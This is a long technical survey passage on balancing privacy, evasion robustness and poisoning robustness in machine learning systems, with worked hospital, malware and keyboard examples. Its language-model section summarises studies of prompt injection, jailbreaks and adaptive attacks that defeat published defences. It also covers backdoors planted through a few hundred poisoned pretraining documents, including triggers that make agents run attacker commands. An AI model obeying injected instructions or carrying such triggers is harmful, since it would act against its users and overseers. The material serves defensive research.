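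Some conflicts disappear when each protection applies only where the system needs it. Szyller and Asokan used DP-SGD for the main data and ordinary training for the watermark images. The watermark recovered fully on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and rose from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10. They question whether the resulting model is still private. The privacy guarantee for the main data should still hold if the watermark images were chosen without using that data, because the extra updates then depend only on those images and on weights that DP-SGD has already protected. DP-SGD does not protect the watermark images.

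The same separation did not resolve the conflicts with adversarial training. When Szyller and Asokan applied adversarial training only to the main data, accuracy under evasion attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 65% to 69%, still far below the 82% reached without a watermark. Radioactive data remained undetectable.

Extra data and pretraining can also move the Pareto front outward, because they reduce the accuracy lost to several protections. Szyller and Asokan object that relying on public data is unrealistic in many industries, including healthcare. Outside data and pretrained models can also introduce poisoning or privacy backdoors, so some of the gain depends on trusting more people.

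A hypothetical design shows how the three protections could work together without interfering with each other. The hospital uses a private teacher ensemble with 500 teachers and 1,000 public X-rays, but trains the student adversarially.

- **Privacy:** The student depends on the patients only through the noisy labels, so adversarial training cannot weaken the guarantee. With Laplace noise of scale 60 on each vote count, the total $\varepsilon$ is about 6 at a $\delta$ of one in a million.
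- **Poisoning:** A vote split 380 to 120 comes out wrong about 2% of the time. If 50 poisoned images changed 50 teachers' votes, this would rise to about 8%. The student would also have little chance to learn the technician's corner mark, as long as the public X-rays don't carry it.
- **Evasion:** The student trains directly against perturbed X-rays, as any adversarially trained model does.

The likely problem with this design is poor accuracy on the main task. The teachers and the student would all have few images to learn from, and the vote would usually suppress rare tumours. The hospital could find out how serious the problem is only by building and testing the system.

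### What a fair joint test must report

Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it. They note that many published results cannot be compared because reliable benchmarks are lacking. In a joint test, all the measurements must come from the same trained model. If a hospital measured privacy on one version of its classifier and evasion robustness on another, it might have no single version that achieves both figures.

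The test should cover all eight ways of switching the three protections on or off, with similar effort spent tuning each version. Suppose a filter alone lowers tumour detection by one point, DP-SGD by three and adversarial training by four. Together, DP-SGD and adversarial training lower it by nine points, two more than the sum of their separate losses, while the losses for the other pairs add up. If there is no further interaction when the hospital combines all three, the loss should be ten points. A measured loss of 13 would mean a three-way effect of three points, which testing only pairs could not detect.

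For each version, the report should give:

- performance on the main task, including rare cases;
- the proven $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, what they protect (an image or a patient), and whether they cover filtering and tuning;
- the share of members that a strong attack catches at a low false-positive rate, with and without poisoned data;
- accuracy under evasion attacks designed for that version, including one that doesn't use gradients;
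- backdoor success for several triggers and amounts of poison.

Tests should also combine the attacks, because a model may resist poisoned training data and altered inputs separately but fail when one attacker uses both.

Repeated training runs are essential. In Duddu and colleagues' UTKFace experiments, the backdoor success rate averaged 57% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Two such averages could easily differ by 30 points by chance, which would hide most interactions. Testing leakage properly requires still more training. If each of the eight versions needed 128 networks for LiRA, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the hospital would have to train 1,024 networks before varying the amount of poison.

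## The three properties in large language models

Suppose the hospital also runs an assistant built on a large language model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. The assistant reads patient records, looks up guidelines and drafts replies to emails. The hospital still wants privacy, evasion robustness and poisoning robustness, but the attacks take different forms.

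The model could leak text it was trained on, such as a patient's letter that the hospital used to fine-tune it. It could also leak private text from its context (the input it is processing), such as another patient's record. DP training limits only the first kind of leak, because the context isn't training data.

In large language models, evasion means using text to make the model break its rules. In a jailbreak, the user writes that text, while in a prompt injection someone else hides instructions in a document or email that the model reads for an innocent user. The pixel budget $r$ has no obvious equivalent because the attacker can write anything, so testers mostly report the share of attacks that succeed.

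Poison can enter through web text, through the examples used for tuning, or through documents the assistant retrieves while answering, which doesn't involve training. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. Such a document works much like a prompt injection, and either one can also cause a privacy breach if the assistant can open patient records.

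### A privately pretrained model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon\le 2$ with $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

By the earlier estimate, the noise for a hospital network with a million parameters was 2.3 times as long as the longest possible gradient at $\varepsilon=1$. VaultGemma has a thousand times as many parameters, but each update averages the gradients of about 518,000 sequences. By a similar calculation, its noise is only 4% as long as the longest possible gradient. Few organisations could train a model this way, since it required both the data and 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

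The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a page that appears seven times, the guarantee weakens to at least $\varepsilon=14$, which raises the factor in the bound from 7.4 to 1.2 million. Someone whose address appears on 50 web pages has no meaningful guarantee.

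To check for memorisation, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This is good evidence against copying, though the test would not detect paraphrased secrets.

The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two ordinary models.

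| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |

The VaultGemma report concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which fits Feldman's argument that private training limits what a model can learn from rare records.

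A follow-up, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), measured what percentage of the claims in each model's writing were true. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2%, 51.9% and 27.7%. No larger open-weight model with private pretraining seems to have followed VaultGemma.

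If the hospital tuned VaultGemma on its own letters, the guarantee would still cover the pretraining data but not the letters. The definition of DP does not imply that private pretraining would help protect them. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes VaultGemma in an audit of whether private pretraining changes how a model responds to sensitive data in later tuning.

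### Why more data may not dilute the poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoor failed when the researchers used 100 documents.

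The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs therefore looks misleadingly small when testers state it as a share of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, a backdoor's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

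Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of three models, tuned each model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer, and checked whether a trigger could make the model run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all the clean tuning.

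| Parameters | Trigger of ordinary text | Trigger of rare symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The 0.1% of poison in this experiment was about 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Hu and colleagues still saw some successes in the largest model when they reduced the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

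The effects of other poison seem to survive tuning less well in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied planted web discussions that favour one answer over another, with no trigger. After tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible. Ordinary tuning data can change how a model answers ordinary questions, but it rarely contains an attacker's trigger, so it does little to remove the backdoor. The models and tuning methods also differed, so this explanation needs testing.

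### What ε = 2 guarantees against 250 documents

By the group bound, 250 poisoned records at VaultGemma's $\varepsilon=2$ can multiply an outcome's probability by up to

$$e^{250\times 2}=e^{500}\approx 10^{217},$$

so the guarantee offers no proven protection. It runs out long before 250. If a behaviour had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing after clean training, six poisoned records could raise that to 16%, and with seven the bound exceeds 100%.

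Even $e^{500}$ is too favourable to the defender. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which is longer than one of VaultGemma's protected sequences, so 250 of them would fill at least 410 sequences. Limiting the factor to 2.7 would then require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0024.

A rough calculation suggests that the attack could work, though the empty bound alone doesn't show this. VaultGemma's training went through its data about four times, and each time a sequence could add at most $C$, the clipping length, to the sum of the gradients. Over 100,000 updates, the noise in any one direction adds up to a standard deviation of about $194C$. One sequence contributes at most about $4C$, which is small compared with the noise. If 410 poisoned sequences all pushed in the same direction, they could contribute about $1{,}670C$, more than eight times the noise. Real gradients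 change direction during training, and clean text may counteract the poison, so only a poisoning experiment on VaultGemma could show whether the attack works, and nobody seems to have published one.

### Private tuning against backdoors

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) directly measured the effect of poisoning during tuning. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They inserted a nonsense word as a trigger in some of the 67,349 training records and gave those records the attacker's label. The table shows how often the trigger worked, averaged over five runs.

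| Poisoned records | Ordinary tuning | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=8$ | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private tuning almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records, halved the success rate of one planted with 673, and had no useful effect on one planted with 3,367. Accuracy on clean reviews fell from about 96% to 94% at $\varepsilon=8$ and to 88–90% at $\varepsilon=1$.

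Waheed and colleagues say that this pattern follows Ma and colleagues' bound. The direction of the effect is consistent with the bound, but the bound is too loose to explain the size. At $\varepsilon=8$, it allows a single record to multiply a probability by 2,981, so it doesn't explain why 67 records should fail. The two privacy settings also performed almost equally well despite very different amounts of noise, so most of the protection probably came from clipping, as it did in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

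In the same study, a filter that deletes words that another language model flags as out of place did better when there was a lot of poison. It held the trigger's success rate to about 8% at every amount of poison, but lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Such a filter can easily find a nonsense word, but the ordinary text that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger would be much harder to find.

All of this concerns poison in the tuning data. Private tuning might even help preserve a backdoor from pretraining, because it limits how much the clean examples can change the model. No one appears to have tested this.

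Private tuning helps against one attack that uses a tampered base model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), whoever releases the model plants a backdoor in it to extract the data that others later use to tune it. Without DP, the five reported extraction scores for an eight-billion-parameter model ranged from 14 to 90. With DP-SGD, all five were below 5, even at $\varepsilon=100$. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) also reports less leakage at large values of $\varepsilon$, with a loss of accuracy that depends on the tuning method.

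The guarantee at $\varepsilon=100$ is meaningless, so this protection lasts only until someone finds a better attack. Feng and Tramèr's warning against loose guarantees with untrusted base models therefore still applies.

### Testing defences against hostile prompts

Evasion defences for language models, like earlier ones for images, have often failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting its attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

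Later work suggests the problem remains. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with ones that adapt to the defence. For one small model, the highest success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used increasingly capable AI models as attackers, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the defending models resisted less as the attackers improved.

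Adaptive attacks don't always succeed, however. In another experiment in the same paper, an adaptive attacker with a small budget broke 6 of 80 scenarios, while a ready-made attack broke 2. A hospital that tested its assistant against last year's attacks would have to repeat the test as better attacks become available.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an attacker that improved its prompts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. However, the testers had planted the secrets, so they knew what the filter should look for. A hospital's filter would have a harder task because a patient's history can leak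 in many different wordings.

None of these tests shows whether a privately tuned model resists hostile prompts better or worse than an ordinary one. There seems to be no published adaptive test of that question. The results for image classifiers don't answer it either, since they varied with the training settings and concerned small changes to pixels.

### Side effects of safety tuning

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It measured how defences against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks in 32 language models changed the risks they were not meant to address. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, and in most of those the untargeted risk increased. If the study used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce only about eight significant results.

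Some of the defences were forms of safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meng and colleagues warn that such a model may look safer when asked directly for private information, yet leak more under an extraction attack. A hospital that tested its assistant only by asking for patients' details and counting the refusals could therefore wrongly conclude that the tuning had made those details safer.

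They also checked four of the increases by giving the undefended model a similar amount of harmless tuning. The increases didn't appear, so the defence itself probably caused them. In five cases, they then froze the parameters that seemed to affect both risks while applying the defence. This offset 35% to 196% of the increase and still met their target for the original risk, so at least some of these conflicts come from the training method and can be avoided.

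The study leaves out much of what the hospital needs to know. It measures misuse by how often a model fails to refuse direct requests, which does not show how well the model resists an adaptive attacker. Only one of the 32 models was trained with DP-SGD, at $\varepsilon=8$, and the study did not assess poisoning.

Safety tuning also differs from adversarial tuning, in which developers train the model on attacks made against it. Song and colleagues found that the equivalent for image classifiers exposed more training data. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether adversarial tuning changes memorisation in language models. Researchers could test this by tuning two copies of a model for the same length of time, one on attacks and one on harmless text, and comparing how much of the original training data each reveals.

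### Keeping prompts to catch attackers

If an attacker needs hundreds of rounds, a hospital that logs and screens prompts can notice the pattern and block the account before an attempt succeeds. But the log also contains everything that doctors and patients typed. A thief or a curious employee could read it directly, without membership inference, and training the model with DP would not prevent this.

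Using the log to improve the screening filter creates further risks. The filter could memorise private prompts. *Rapid Poison* (2026) also shows that attackers can plant blind spots in a filter when its operators retrain it on observed attacks.

Deleting the log sooner reduces the amount of private text at risk but makes slow attacks harder to detect. Suppose the assistant receives 2,000 prompts a day. A 30-day log holds 60,000 prompts and a two-day log holds 4,000. Someone who makes ten attempts a day for a month leaves 300 attempts in the longer log but at most 20 in the shorter one. An attacker who tries 300 prompts in one afternoon is equally visible in both. The hospital could keep only suspicious prompts for longer, but if the screen wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, the hospital would still keep about 7,300 private prompts a year.

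Screening on the user's own device keeps the text out of the log. This works better against prompt injection, where the user is the victim and has good reason to let the device check incoming email, than against jailbreaks. A user attempting a jailbreak is the attacker, and can switch the screening off or practise against it in private until something gets through. Screening on one device also can't link attempts made from several accounts.

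The device could instead disguise the prompt before sending it. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies local DP to the characters of a prompt. The choice of unit matters here too, because protecting each character can still leave a longer string exposed. With simple randomised response at $\varepsilon=5$ per digit, a nine-digit patient number would arrive unchanged 59% of the time. At $\varepsilon=2$ this falls below 0.1%, but the same noise on every character would make most prompts unreadable to the assistant and to anyone screening them for attacks. As with other uses of local DP, attackers could send their prompts without adding the noise.

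Separating permissions avoids much of this conflict, because it limits what a successful attack can do and doesn't require anyone to read the prompts. For example, the part of the assistant that reads incoming emails might be unable to access patient records or send messages. An injected instruction could still corrupt a summary, but it could not send a record to a stranger. The same limits would apply if the misbehaviour came from a backdoor, but they would not stop the model from reproducing text it had memorised in training.

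Restricting these permissions makes an assistant less convenient to use. An assistant that must read an email, look up a record and send a reply needs all three permissions for one task, so a person has to approve the step that combines them. If people receive 50 approval requests a day, they will probably stop reading them.

The evidence for separated permissions is promising but limited. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attackers failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action, while a defence that relied on the model's handling of text did somewhat worse against them than the 94% it had achieved against fixed attacks. Twelve attempts prove little, so the case for separated permissions rests mainly on the paper's formal proof about its own design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody yet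 knows whether action-level controls in general can withstand a strong attacker who knows the rules and optimises against them.

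## How a system owner can set priorities

Restricting what an assistant can do limits the damage from an attack without changing the model. A hospital can treat its X-ray classifier the same way. If it closes off an attack somewhere else in the system, it doesn't have to pay for that protection with missed tumours. It therefore makes sense to look for such fixes before comparing models, in roughly this order:

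1. State the primary objective and the harm that each kind of failure would cause.
2. Fix the minimums that law and safety demand, and drop any design that misses one.
3. For each attack, judge who has both the access and a motive to carry it out.
4. Remove the risks that a change outside the model can remove.
5. Compare the remaining designs on a Pareto plot, under the threats that are left.
6. Write down which protections the owner relaxed, by how much and why, and when to review the decision.

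The owner sets minimum requirements before comparing designs because a single weighted score would let high accuracy make up for any amount of leaked patient data. Suppose the hospital insists on finding 90% of tumours and exposing at most 1% of its training patients. None of the five invented designs from the first comparison meets both requirements. Design A finds 94% of tumours but exposes 8% of patients, and B exposes only 0.3% but finds 88% of tumours. One of the five would still have the highest weighted score, but the hospital would have to collect more data, change how it uses the classifier, or not deploy it.

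A system owner decides on changes outside the model before comparing designs, because those changes alter the threats. If nobody outside the hospital can query the classifier, a design that seemed to leak too much private information may be the best one.

### Official guidance and legal minimums

Government guidance leaves the priorities to the owner. In the US taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that organisations may need to accept trade-offs and "decide which of them to prioritize" based on the system, how they will use it and what else it could affect. Because acceptable risk depends too much on the application, they do not recommend a level. They also deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the known attacks and the limits of the defences.

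The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses that its *Machine learning principles* are not a checklist. They advise owners to model threats to the whole system. For example, an owner should know what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how staff would notice, since the model can't be relied on to detect the rise itself.

Principle 2.4, "Choose a model that maximises security and performance", advises owners to try several types of model, starting with simple and interpretable ones, and to justify any extra complexity by the performance they need. A model with too much capacity for its data may memorise more training records, give attackers room to hide malware, and behave unreliably on a larger share of possible inputs.

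This advice suits DP-SGD, whose noise grows with the number of parameters. It suits adversarial training less well, because the larger networks on RobustBench were more accurate and more robust. The NCSC treats robustness as a likely part of performance, so an owner who needs evasion robustness could use the same principle to justify a larger model.

In the European Union, the law sets some minimums. The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hospital that develops a classifier and puts it into service for its own use, under its own name, counts as a provider as well as a user.

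Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article therefore addresses all three protections but sets no minimum figure for any of them.

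*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Pinsent Masons' *Law delaying EU’s ‘high-risk’ AI rules finalised*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, did not roll back any rules that already applied.

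A diagnostic classifier that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. The amended Act also allows the EU to limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for some products covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which, so some providers can't yet know exactly what Article 15 will require.

Data-protection law continues to apply alongside the Act, with two exceptions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, and an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, but it doesn't specify a value of $\varepsilon$. These duties already apply, so the hospital can't treat the delay until 2027 or 2028 as permission to train on patient data without safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments widen the legal basis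 for some processing of personal data to detect bias. This could help an owner check whether a protection has reduced accuracy for a minority group.

Allouah and colleagues write that the AI Act "explicitly mandates transparency in robustness and privacy trade-offs". They cite the Commission's 2021 proposal without naming an article. The nearest match in the law as adopted in 2024 is Annex IV, which requires a provider's technical documentation to cover decisions about trade-offs made in meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. That documentation is for regulators, and the annex does not single out privacy and robustness. The Act therefore supports a narrower claim, that providers must document some trade-offs.

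### Controls outside the model

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies can deal with attacks more cheaply by changing the system around the model. Several of its suggestions fit the hospital.

To guard against poisoning, the hospital could digitally sign each training image together with its label. Any later change would invalidate the signature, and the hospital could go back to an earlier version of the data. But the technician in the running example tampers with images before anyone signs them. The poisoned image would have a valid signature, though the hospital could use that signature to find other images from the same clinic.

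A second reader elsewhere would probably notice tumours labelled "healthy". NCSC also suggests splitting a dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it. Neither check would reliably stop someone from marking X-rays that really are healthy. That kind of poison worked well against adversarially trained networks. NCSC advises using untrusted data only as a last resort, because techniques for finding poison have mostly been tested in academic settings.

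To protect privacy, the hospital could let only its own staff query the classifier, and show them an image's place in the reading queue instead of a score such as 99.9%. NCSC recommends giving each user no more detail than they need. It also warns that some attacks need only the classifier's answer, so hiding scores makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

Evasion often takes many queries, so limiting access helps against it too. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. They suggest retraining every quarter so that attacks prepared against the old model stop working. They don't mention that retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee. Four models trained on the same patients at $\varepsilon=1$ each can add up to $\varepsilon=4$, which raises the factor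 in the privacy bound from 2.7 to 55.

Two of their other suggestions also have side effects. Merging rare classes into an "other" class makes DP easier, but a classifier trained that way can't identify the type of a rare tumour. Watermarking the working copy of the data helps trace a thief, but Szyller and Asokan found that a watermark can weaken evasion robustness. An owner should therefore test these controls together with the model.

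Human review catches widespread attacks better than isolated ones. Suppose radiologists give a careful second reading to a random 2% of the images the classifier scored as healthy. If an attacker altered 100 of those images, the radiologists would pick at least one altered image 87% of the time, but if the attacker altered only one patient's X-ray, they would pick it only 2% of the time.

Relying only on controls outside the model is risky. Access limits stop working once someone steals the model's weights, whereas a differential privacy guarantee still holds. Screening inputs for adversarial examples is as hard as building a robust model. Staff may also stop checking a classifier that is nearly always right.

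The judgement about motive can also become outdated. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore recommend keeping robustness in long-term plans.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues support their advice with a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The expected losses per prediction are then

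$$\text{ordinary}=c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p$$

$$\text{robust}=\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z).$$

Setting them equal gives the largest loss of accuracy at which the robust model is still worthwhile:

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}.$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z=pA$. With $A=95\%$ and 1% of inputs being attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an attack does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose up to 16 points and still be the better choice. The relative harm of an attack therefore matters as much as its frequency.

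Training a robust model also costs more. If the extra cost comes to $D$ per prediction and both kinds of error cost $c$, the robust model is worthwhile only when

$$c>\frac{D}{pA-z},$$

and never when $z\ge pA$. For example, suppose robust training costs an extra $50,000, spread over a million predictions, and loses half a point of accuracy. With the same $A$ and $p$, each error would have to cost more than about $11.

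The assumption about the robust model is too generous. In Bunzel's comparison, robust CIFAR-10 models lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy on average and were right on only 53.4% of attacked images. If $s_o$ and $s_r$ are the attack's success rates against the ordinary and robust models, a more realistic condition is

$$p\,c_a\,(s_o-s_r)>(1-p)\,c_n\,z .$$

At a 1% attack rate, the average robust model would then be worthwhile only if an attack did at least 14 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The original formula gives a threshold of about nine times. This correction strengthens Raff and colleagues' case against robust models.

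Other parts of their case are weaker. They rate the probability of poisoning as close to zero for the average company, but this is their own judgement. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which used 250 documents, is a reason to doubt it for models trained on web text. They also call leakage of training data "solvable" with DP, which they describe as easy to add. That understates how much accuracy a model can lose when it needs a small $\varepsilon$.

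The attack rate $p$ is also hard to know, and it may rise if attackers hear that the model is easy to fool. Raff and colleagues suggest carefully checking a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on $p$. If 300 checks find no attack, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the checkers would recognise an attack.

### Malware detection

Raff and colleagues make an exception for organisations such as governments and banks, whose attackers are powerful or well rewarded, and for companies whose models go into other people's products. They also find robust methods most useful when attackers can take a product apart. Malware detectors are a clear example, since anyone can buy one, including people who write malware.

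In one case study by Raff and colleagues, outsiders extracted a list that an antivirus product used to recognise harmless programs. Adding material from that list to malicious files then made them pass as harmless. Query limits don't help when the detector runs on the attacker's computer. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

The vendor mainly wants to block malware with few false alarms. Privacy matters less if the vendor keeps customers' personal documents out of the training data. Poisoning matters more if the vendor learns from files that strangers submit. The invented figures below compare three designs for handling evasion. An ordinary error costs $10 and a successful evasion costs $200. Design A uses an ordinary model, B adds hand-written rules and frequent updates to that model, and C uses a robust model. The last three columns give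 the expected loss per 10,000 files, including the extra running cost, at different attack rates.

| Design | Errors on ordinary files | Evasion success | Extra cost | Attacks 0.01% | Attacks 0.1% | Attacks 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 1.0% | 90% | $0 | $1,180 | $2,799 | $18,990 |
| B: ordinary plus controls | 1.2% | 40% | $200 | $1,480 | $2,199 | $9,388 |
| C: robust | 3.0% | 10% | $500 | $3,520 | $3,697 | $5,470 |

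A is cheapest when fewer than about 0.04% of files are attacks, B between 0.04% and 0.35%, and C above that. If the vendor checked 3,000 random files and found no attacks, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.1%. This would rule out C, but choosing between A and B would take about 7,500 checks.

The table also assumes that attackers don't learn the rules. At an attack rate of 0.1%, B would lose its advantage over A once about 70% of evasion attempts succeeded. A vendor should therefore test B against people who know the rules, as it would test a robust model.

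The right kind of robustness depends on how attackers change files. Raff and colleagues note that attackers can evade detectors with widely available "packing" tools, which disguise a file's contents. Training against small numerical changes would not address this. One alternative is a detector whose score can only rise as a file gains features, so adding harmless-looking material can't lower it. But such a detector can't use signs that a file is legitimate, which may increase false alarms.

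### Hospital diagnosis

The hospital has fewer likely attackers. Raff and colleagues argue that someone who could alter an X-ray undetected could more easily change the patient's record, and that attackers currently prefer to extort hospitals with ransomware. That makes evasion unlikely, but a missed tumour can be fatal, so the hospital still has reason to guard against image tampering. If the scanner signed each image, the software that carries images to the classifier could not alter one unnoticed.

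The way doctors use the classifier limits the harm further. As long as radiologists eventually read the low-scoring images, an altered X-ray delays a diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. If the hospital stopped reading low-scoring images to save time, the same attack would become much more dangerous even though the classifier had not changed.

This leaves a choice between designs A and B from the first comparison. Out of 1,000 tumours, A finds 60 more than B. If only staff can query the classifier and its weights stay inside the hospital, an insurer has no easy way to exploit A's leakage, so the hospital could reasonably choose A. The hospital would then rely heavily on checking where its training images came from, because A is the design most vulnerable to a backdoor.

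If the hospital plans to give the classifier to its partner clinics, B is the safer choice for privacy. Anyone with a copy could run membership inference without limits, and the hospital couldn't undo the leak by changing its access rules later. The hospital would have to weigh that risk against the tumours that B misses, or it could keep A in-house and let the clinics send in images.

### A phone keyboard

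A keyboard's main objective is to suggest words that people accept. Users type passwords, addresses and medical details, so the maker should set a firm minimum for privacy. The guarantee should cover everything one person types, because the same secret may appear in many messages. Allouah and colleagues describe Google's keyboard as combining secure aggregation with an $\varepsilon$ below 10 per phone. That bound on $\varepsilon$ is a loose guarantee on its own.

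Evasion matters little for a phone keyboard, since people who type strange text mostly affect their own suggestions. Poisoning is a much bigger concern because anyone with a phone may be able to take part in training. A single bad suggestion does little harm, but a poisoned keyboard can repeat it to many users. If 100 million people each type 50 sentences a day, and a backdoor makes the keyboard suggest a fraudulent web address in one sentence out of 10,000, the address would appear 500,000 times a day.

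The maker can prevent much of this without seeing anyone's update. A fixed rule that the keyboard never suggests web addresses would remove the reward for that attack. Releasing each new model to 1% of phones first would give staff a chance to notice odd suggestions and return to the previous version. During training, limiting the length of updates would help, as it did in Naseri and colleagues' experiments. A large group of coordinated phones could still shift the suggestions towards a product or a political slogan, which no simple rule would catch. The maker accepts this risk in return for hiding individual updates.

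### Whether to favour two properties out of three

Allouah and colleagues advise owners to choose two of privacy, robustness and efficiency, and to relax the third by a stated amount. They use "robustness" to mean resistance to malicious participants and corrupted data, so it doesn't cover evasion. Efficiency includes computing time, communication, and the accuracy lost compared with an undefended model.

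| System | Favoured | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals training together | Privacy, efficiency | Robustness |
| Vehicle fleets | Robustness, efficiency | Privacy |
| Phone keyboards | Privacy, efficiency | Robustness |
| Personal tuning of language models | Privacy, partial robustness | Efficiency |

This qualitative map describes what designers seem to have chosen, which doesn't show that they chose well. The advice is also hard to apply to hospitals. Allouah and colleagues write that robustness must dominate in safety-critical settings and that privacy may take precedence in healthcare, but diagnosis is both safety-critical and part of healthcare.

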